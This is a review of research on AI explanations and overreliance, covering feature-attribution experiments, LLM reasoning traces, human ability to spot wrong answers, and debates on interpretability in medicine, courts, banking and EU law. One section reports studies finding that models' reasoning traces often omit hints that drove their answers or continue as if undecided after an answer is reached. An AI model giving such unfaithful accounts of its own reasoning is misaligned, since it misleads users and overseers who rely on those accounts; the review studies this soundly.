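Hunsicker and colleagues' study of job applicants is harder to reconcile with the verifiability account, because participants could check the explanations. Each chart showed how five features, such as work experience, final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered an applicant's score, and the applicant's CV was on the same page. One applicant had an above-average grade, spoke fluent English and was an expert in the required software. The chart for this applicant's inaccurate score showed the grade as a strong disadvantage and the English skills as another.

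Participants noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from those scores by an average of 27 points out of 100, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. According to an exploratory analysis, though, the charts led participants to correct the inaccurate scores less. The charts also made participants feel that they understood the system better.

Fok and Weld could reply that the charts allowed only partial verification. A participant could see that the system had misjudged a grade, but still had to decide what score the applicant deserved. Another explanation, from the cost-benefit account, is that comparing five bars with a CV is about as much work as rating the applicant from the CV, and participants apparently had little to gain from extra care. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody measured how much effort the comparison took or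 whether participants attempted it.

Together, the two accounts predict that an explanation should reduce overreliance when it lets people check the answer, checking is much easier than doing the task, and people have a reason to check. The hard mazes met all three conditions. The explanations of the dropout forecasts didn't let people check the answer, and checking the job application ratings probably wasn't much easier than doing the task. A better test would use one realistic task and vary the conditions separately, for example by paying some participants for accurate ratings and placing the relevant line of the CV beside each bar.

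### Judging reliance without hindsight

Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of overreliance. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details and an AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. Under that definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately for the applicant who repaid and too much for the one who defaulted, even though the officer had no way to distinguish them.

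They propose judging the strategy instead. A person relies on an AI appropriately if they accept its answer when, given what they know at the time, the AI is more likely than they are to be right. For example, an experienced photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure most of the time but overrides it in snow, where it often goes wrong. On this view, it isn't careless to accept an answer from a system that is almost always right, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

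This definition is fairer to individuals but harder to apply, because researchers need to know how likely both the person and the AI were to be right in that kind of case. Counting how often people accept the AI's mistakes is still useful for comparing groups. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, students with and without explanations received wrong advice about equally often, so bad luck can't easily explain why those with explanations followed it further.

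## What reasoning shown by language models does to trust

A feature-attribution chart is calculated from the model, so even a misleading chart has some definite connection to the output. A language model's explanation of its own answer is just more text from the model, and it tends to be fluent whether or not the answer is right. Users rarely have to ask for an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots seldom give an answer alone, probably because companies train them on human preferences and people prefer longer responses.

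The reasoning a model shows users may be its reasoning trace, a summary of that trace (possibly by another model) or a post-hoc explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the raw traces and show users what appear to be summaries. A summary can misdescribe the trace, which can itself misdescribe how the model produced its answer.

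Many users take a language model's stated reasoning at face value. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine treated its responses as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses contained numbered steps or sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view, and one of them thought ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

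### How faithful the traces are

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader who takes length as a sign of faithfulness will be misled.

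Traces can also give a false impression of when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine fairly small models and found that they had often reached an answer internally before it appeared in the trace, which continued as if the question were still open. Writing the trace could still make the answer more accurate.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean sticking to a source text. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its trace typically described the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. A Claude Sonnet model's traces usually contained arguments that the source was misinformation, which at least gives the reader a reason to look at the source again.

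As Fok and Weld argued, people may still be able to use an unfaithful explanation to check an answer. Several experiments have tested whether people succeed in doing this with a language model's reasoning.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people across several experiments to read a language model's explanations and estimate the probability that its answers were correct. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see and which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

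In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the academic questions.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", which is not a meaningful difference.

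The wording mattered more. People's confidence was much lower when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates tracked accuracy better. Participants' own answers did not improve, however. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

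Kim and colleagues tested what people do with explanations in an experiment with 308 participants. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, after seeing a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation written by ChatGPT, some included links to sources, and some had both. The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong:

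| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as earlier kinds of explanation often had. Sources increased acceptance of right answers but reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

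Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who open sources may be more careful, so this doesn't prove that opening them helped. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, adding one raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If those effects stay the same, an explanation raises average accuracy when the AI is right more than 8.7 ÷ (6.5 + 8.7) ≈ 57% of the time. A good system easily exceeds that threshold on most factual questions, but with explanations, its users would catch fewer of its mistakes.

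Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which means Brazil has only about half of the total. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though the evidence against them was on the screen, and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions evidently helped people reject wrong answers, but with only three of them, something else about those questions may have contributed.

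### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning when people could hardly check the answer. They gave five groups of about 25 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had solved four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

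One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The results were:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
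| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, the figure for the trace is

54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0) ≈ 41.9%

Someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50% on average, however many they accepted.

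The researchers conclude in the abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and add in the introduction that both significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. The second claim contradicts their own figures, in which false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. The first claim doesn't fit the results for traces either. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones at almost exactly the same rate. (A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures, which imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 55%.) The first claim fits the post-hoc explanation, a one-sided argument, a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, but acceptance of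 right ones rose by 13.6.

None of the significance tests compares the trace with the answer alone, because they all use the group given arguments for and against as the comparison. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives a range of 2 to 28 points for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers, and −14 to +14 points for its effect on acceptance of wrong ones. The experiment is too small to show whether the trace helped people quite a lot or persuaded them without helping.

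The case for presenting both sides is also tentative. People who saw arguments for and against judged the answers significantly more accurately than those who saw only the answer (*p* = 0.032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided argument (*p* = 0.017). But the paper reports 12 tests of people's judgments, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about half the time even if nothing had any effect. People who saw the trace were just as accurate as those who saw both sides, at about 60%.

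After each problem, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. But the one-sided arguments were written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had no access to R1's reasoning. It was told to explain why the given answer was correct, and it did so for both right and wrong answers. So the text that people found most informative about R1's reasoning was not a record of that reasoning. If a company kept whichever type of explanation its users rated highest, as Lipton feared, it would choose the one with which participants accepted the most wrong answers.

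People accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgments were less accurate when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%). They may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so these results don't show that finding a trace helpful made people careless.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

A reader who can't check an answer may still notice that the reasoning is bad. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral judgments in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture of a social situation, a short description of it, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers left some of it intact and edited the rest to remove an important step, introduce a contradiction or add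 an invented detail.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments, on a scale from 1 to 7. The verdict was "right" if it matched the label that human annotators had given the situation:

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
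| No planted error | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The verdict affected trust more than the reasoning did. People trusted a system that contradicted itself but reached the right verdict more than one that reasoned without a planted error but reached the wrong verdict. Distrusting a system whose moral judgment seems wrong is reasonable, but people can also end up trusting a system that reasons badly because its verdict seems right.

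People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but disagreement apparently made them readier to report an error and hardly better at finding one. Subtracting false alarms leaves 51 points for contradictions when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For missing steps, the figures are 27 and 21.

Missing steps were the hardest error to spot, and Park and colleagues found they were also the most common in reasoning from six other models. Some participants may have noticed the gap but thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. The researchers describe agreement and trust as largely unchanged by missing steps, although trust fell by a statistically significant 0.37 points.

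The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" in others. Participants reported an error in 50% of cases when the tone was hesitant, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. These averages must include reasoning with no planted error, since participants flagged about 58% of the flawed versions overall. Fewer false alarms could therefore explain part of the decline, although Park and colleagues report that the decline was largest for missing steps.

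Tone had no significant effect on trust, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that expressions of doubt greatly reduced confidence. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" is a direct warning about the answer, while a "perhaps" in the middle of an argument is easy to overlook. People may also doubt one answer without changing their opinion of the whole system.

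### The format of the reasoning

A designer can also lay out the same reasoning in different ways. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. They kept only the problems that it solved correctly in every format, and planted one mistake in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes then looked for mistakes. The results for the four formats that matter most here were:

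| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Mistakes located | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of sub-problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer reasoning presented as a plan or as sub-problems but check it better in plain text. The preference is slight, since 13 people chose the plan, 11 chose the sub-problems and 11 chose the plain text. People were much better at locating mistakes in the plain text than in the plan, but only slightly better than in the sub-problems.

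The false-alarm rates rest on very few judgments, because each person saw each format only once in this task. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8%, for example, would be 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons. For the factual problems, the researchers planted mistakes only in the sub-problem and template formats, so the scores for locating mistakes don't all come from the same mix of problems.

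Participants said they would rely most on plain text, the format in which they judged the reasoning most accurately. This is fairly encouraging, if the pattern holds. Their stated preferences matched their performance less well. More people chose sub-problems than plain text as the best format for locating mistakes, although with sub-problems they reported more nonexistent mistakes than with any other format.

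### Do results from older models still hold?

These experiments used models of very different ages. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini. Kim and colleagues collected responses from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, and Park and colleagues edited reasoning from GPT-4V, an older model. DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025, and the newest model, the GPT-5 version in the experiment on formats, dates from August 2025.

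Later experiments partly repeat the older findings. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and in a later experiment with DeepSeek R1, people still judged only 53% to 60% of answers correctly. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the R1 experiment, the one-sided argument also did this slightly, but the trace and the summary did not. None of the later experiments described here varied whether people saw sources, so the most promising result in the experiment with Theta is still based only on responses from 2024.

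Newer models also make fewer mistakes, which changes what the measures mean. Suppose people accept answers at the same rates as those who saw R1's traces, but the AI is right 90% of the time. False trust would then be

0.1 × 54.0 / (0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 54.0) ≈ 7%

This looks much better than 41.9%, yet people would still accept 54% of the wrong answers they saw.

Rare mistakes also make it harder to tell whether an explanation informs people or just persuades them. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were 29% more accurate and 25% more confident with a language model's explanations than without them. If the model was usually right, persuasion alone could explain both gains. Better models may also write more convincing explanations for their wrong answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment that used R1's answers, this time with a current model and problems it still often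 gets wrong.

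## Should AI systems be interpretable? Later arguments for and against

If explanations do so little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, developers might do better to directly pursue the benefits they hoped explanations would bring. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is only a means to other things people usually want, such as a justified decision or one that doesn't discriminate. There may be several ways to get those, so treating interpretability as the goal "artificially constrains the solution space".

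A bank worried about discrimination, for example, can compare how often its model refuses applicants from different ethnic groups who have similar finances. It doesn't have to look inside the model, and doing so might not show whether the model discriminates, because the causes of an output are not the same as its justification. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) reports the analogy that tracing an output through a neural network is like answering a question about your reasons by describing how your neurons are firing.

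The main difficulty is that a test finds only the faults someone thought to test for. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which showed what equipment the hospital had used. Few people would have thought to check for that. Reading a model can reveal faults that nobody predicted, though not reliably, since the reader has to recognise them. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest when people can say exactly what they want and measure it. Krishnan accepts that it isn't a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

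### Accuracy and patients' health

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine, because the aim is for patients to get better. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his best-known examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

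London also points out that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. He concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, careful testing protects patients better than a plausible explanation does. If an opaque system detects 950 of 1,000 cancers and an interpretable one detects 930, a hospital that chooses the interpretable one will miss 20 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits outweigh such losses.

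In the asthma case, a model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In response, London proposes approving each system only for the specific task it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, then at Monash University, reply that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors may not act on its output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Such aversion is most common among experts in the field and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

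Some invented numbers show how a less accurate system could then do more good. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 80% of patients correctly, an opaque system 95% and a readable one 92%. If doctors follow the opaque system for a random 60% of patients and the readable one for 90%, the shares of correct diagnoses are

opaque: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%

readable: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8%

The opaque system does better again if doctors follow it for more than 72% of patients. The argument therefore depends on how doctors behave, and there is little evidence that interpretability improves their use of AI. Haag found almost no average benefit from adding explanations to an AI's answers, although that research mostly tested explanations of opaque models. Cadario and colleagues also made people more willing to use an algorithm with a flow chart, without changing the algorithm, so a model may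 not need to be readable for people to accept it.

The Monash philosophers also argue that some doctors don't need the most accurate system. In one study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For that purpose, seeing why the software chose an area may matter more than having the most accurate system. Patients may have other priorities. The same paper cites a study of citizens' juries in which members of the public were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

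*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) challenges the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. The same applies to AI models, which may become unreliable when their input data change. Cinà and colleagues add that explanations could help researchers discard implausible models before paying for a trial.

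London's objection to a *blanket* preference for simplicity still stands, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard don't reject opaque systems altogether. A trial comparing patients' health under each system would settle most cases, but regulators have not always required one. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) report in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that most AI medical devices in the United States had reached the market by being shown equivalent to an existing device, usually without clinical trials. London's case for trusting opaque systems depends on a standard of testing that many of them had not met.

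### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin argues that people don't usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. She concludes that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

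Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
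- of any age with more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A judge can see at once that these rules ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

The simple model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each piece of information wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is

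1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

With the three entries that the rules need, it is about 3%.

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched everything the original model computed, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An approximation can also accuse a model falsely. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with it. This is the reverse of Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, in which the summaries hid a model's use of race. (A model that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups unequally, so her reply concerns how COMPAS works and not whether it is fair.)

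### Does the proposal survive unreadable simple models?

Lipton had pointed out that a huge decision tree or a linear model with thousands of features is no easier to follow than a neural network. That would refute a rule such as "use decision trees", but Rudin doesn't define interpretability by the type of model. She thinks what counts as interpretable depends on the field. For data in tables, she thinks the number of parts in a model is often a useful measure, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She herself criticizes older methods that produce 200 conditions where five would do.

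The algorithm behind the three rules builds this limit into training. It looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* sets the price of an extra rule. Suppose that a list of three rules misclassifies 34% of cases and a list of 20 rules misclassifies 30%. With *λ* = 0.01, the short list wins by 0.37 to 0.50. With *λ* = 0.001, the long one wins by 0.32 to 0.343. The developer therefore still decides how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Rudin's claim is that the price is often close to zero, and that readability can even repay it. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms were at most 1% apart on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped the team to find errors in the data and improve the predictions substantially.

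Rudin's proposal survives Lipton's objection, but a short model isn't always easy to understand. A short decision tree that uses individual pixels is still hard to understand, so Rudin also asks for meaningful features. Even with those, people can misread a model, as half of the participants did in a study by Xuan, Small and colleagues. A readable model gives a lawyer or an auditor something definite to examine, but most defendants would still need a lawyer's help to understand it.

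The proposal also has less to offer where no short model is accurate. Rudin says that developers can constrain image models in useful ways without losing accuracy, but admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Nobody has three rules that can replace a language model. A court could still refuse to use a language model to score risk when three rules would predict it equally well. Rudin's suggested mandate would similarly forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well the best readable model they tried had performed. This version is easy to defend because it would give people the figures they need to argue about the trade-off.

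### False reassurance about a single diagnosis

Hospitals that want the accuracy of an opaque model often use post-hoc explanations. Typically, a second algorithm finds a simple function that gives similar outputs, and the doctor sees a description of that function. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because the doctor feels better informed but has not learned the reasons for the prediction. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that investigators looking into a mistake would be studying an approximation instead of the model that caused it.

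Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also criticised such explanations in 2021. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary, the three argued that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single output, because a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and so relies on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place.

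Later evidence on heat maps supports this caution. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study that compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on chest X-rays showing ten conditions. The maps were worse than the experts at locating the signs of disease. They may still have been faithful, since the model itself may have relied on the wrong part of the image. But a doctor looking at a misplaced map would not know whether the map or the model was wrong.

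Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images, where a single pixel means nothing, whereas each feature in a health record has a clear meaning. If the explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result worrying, the doctor has a good reason to doubt the prediction. They also argue that widespread misuse is a reason to train people rather than abandon a tool, noting that scientists still use significance tests even though many of them misunderstand *p*-values.

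The reply about health records is reasonable, but explanations that use meaningful features can still falsely reassure people. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, reasons that cited symptoms and test results moved medical students further towards GPT-4o's wrong diagnoses.

Joshua Hatherley, one of the Monash philosophers, also criticised post-hoc explanations but has since defended them. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) accept that such explanations don't reproduce the model's reasoning. In the 2025 preprint, they argue that the explanations can still give users a functional understanding of the system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions that draw on AI. They don't consider post-hoc explanations a "silver bullet".

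Functional understanding is a realistic goal. After reading many approximate explanations, a doctor can learn that a system relies heavily on age, which is useful to know. The claim about accuracy is weaker because the average benefit across experiments is small. The claim about justification needs care because a reason that justifies a diagnosis may have played no part in producing it. A doctor can honestly say "I agree with the system because your test results point the same way", but can say "the system chose this diagnosis because of your test results" only if that is true.

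### Are machines held to a higher standard?

Doctors' accounts of their own decisions may be no more faithful. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a double standard. They observe, in a passage that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote, that people are often mistaken about their real motives and that their skill at inventing reasons afterwards hides this. If patients accept such reasons from a doctor, it seems unfair to demand a complete account of the mechanism from a machine. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends the field's habit of putting interpretability before completeness as broadly right.

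This is a good argument against banning every opaque system, since a consistent ban would also exclude doctors. But as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out, it doesn't show that opaque and readable systems are equally good. If a readable system has advantages, there is no reason to give them up just because people lack them.

One relevant difference between people and machines is scale. Suppose one in a hundred of a bank's loan officers is prejudiced against a minority. If the bank assigns applicants at random, about 1% of the minority's applicants face that prejudice, but all of them would face it if the bank instead used a single model that had learned it. It is reasonable to examine a decision-maker more closely when its mistakes affect so many more people.

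Another difference is that people usually face consequences for the reasons they give. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that an explanation can build trust between people because the listener can check it, ask others and return to the person who gave it. A doctor caught giving false reasons loses patients' trust, but a customer who receives one automated explanation and never deals with the bank again cannot penalize the bank in the same way.

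Finally, holding machines to a higher standard isn't unfair if they can meet it more easily. Nobody can look inside a judge's mind, but an auditor with access to a model can run it on ten thousand invented defendants who differ only in race. However, this is a reason to demand more *testing* of machines than of people, not necessarily more explanation. The double-standard argument succeeds against people who demand a full explanation of how a machine works merely because they dislike opacity.

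### When the explainer benefits from hiding something

Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist and one of Bordt and Finck's co-authors, thinks much depends on whether the person giving the explanation wants it to be informative. Developers looking for faults in their own model want this, as does a company helping doctors use its diagnostic system. The paper calls these contexts cooperative. A bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue is in an adversarial context, because an informative explanation could be used against the bank.

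A bank can protect itself without lying when it explains a decision to an applicant. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so every method of explanation rests on choices. When they applied four methods to the same prediction from the same model, one gave a large role to the first feature, while another gave the largest role to the ninth. The bank can choose the method, its settings and often the group of people it compares the applicant with. It also chooses the model, and models with similar accuracy can yield different explanations.

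Counterfactuals leave just as much freedom to choose an explanation. With a typical opaque model and a standard German credit dataset of 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Suppose that either a higher income or a clean record would be enough for the applicant with a 60% predicted risk to get the loan. If the bad record may belong to someone else, the bank can avoid an argument by mentioning only the income. The explanation would be true, but the applicant would never learn that the record mattered.

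A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method and its settings. But the bank would still choose the model, and the regulator would have no objective standard for picking the right method. An independent examiner could check whether an explanation agrees with the model, but Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner with enough access to do this properly might as well test the decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the bank any discretion has to forbid opaque models for that purpose and require readable or otherwise restricted ones. This is close to Rudin's position, though they argue from the conflict of interest and not from accuracy.

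Even with cooperation, an exact explanation can be too long for anyone to read. Jessica Hullman, who heard von Luxburg speak in 2023, reports a theoretical result about an extension of Shapley values that also scores combinations of features. These scores describe a model exactly if they cover combinations as large as any that interact in it. The guarantee is most useful for simple models, which need explaining least, because they may require only a few scores. A model with 20 features could need as many as 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, scores.

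The argument is persuasive about explanations that one side chooses alone, but they aren't all worthless. A counterfactual would still help the applicant if the bank had to lend to anyone who returned with the stated income. It would then work as a promise, and it would matter less which of the hundred counterfactuals the bank had picked. It still wouldn't help the applicant show that the original refusal was wrong.

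### Contesting decisions, assigning responsibility and showing respect

That applicant's interest in an explanation has nothing to do with trusting the bank. A good explanation might lower the applicant's trust by showing that the bank made a mistake.

To contest a decision, people need to know what they can dispute, which is often a fact used to make it. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes affected decisions about bail. A defendant could find such an error by reading the completed form, without knowing how the model works. Disputing the rule itself is harder. Someone who thinks it is unfair to count their postcode has to know that the model counted it, and an approximation of the model that leaves the postcode out would not tell them. In both cases, as Lipton noted, people also need a way to get the decision changed.

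Assigning responsibility has similar requirements. After a wrongful refusal, someone has to establish whether the data, the model or the person using it was at fault. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* that current explanations often can't support judgments of blame, because they don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision. These explanations may even help people avoid blame. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an account of research on tools such as COMPAS, describes "liability shielding" in institutions where an official's judgment counts for less than the machine's supposedly evidence-based score. Adding an explanation to the score could make it even easier for officials to defer to the machine.

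For some of these purposes, information about the institution may be more useful than information about the output. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose "institutional explanations" for medical AI. Knowing who tested a system, on which patients, and who is responsible for its mistakes could help an injured patient more than a heat map would.

Respect is the reason that fits worst with Krishnan's view of interpretability as a means to something else. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise oppose requiring explanations in medicine, think the hospital should use a readable model here even if it is less accurate. Patients are entitled to know in advance what rules the hospital will use to choose between them. A patient who loses out is likely to ask why someone else's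 claim came first, and telling them that the ranking is very accurate doesn't answer that question.

The case is even stronger for public authorities. Bordt and colleagues mention the view that an opaque official decision undermines human dignity, especially because citizens can't simply switch to another government. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses a related political argument that AI in high-stakes decisions must be explainable to be legitimate. These arguments require an explanation to be faithful, since giving someone a soothing but false reason shows them no respect, and to address what the person cares about. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

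### The legal right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people some of what these arguments call for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was unclear how much explanation this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a partial answer in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company's credit agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling therefore gives counterfactuals some legal support, but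 it does not settle which of the many possible ones a company should offer.

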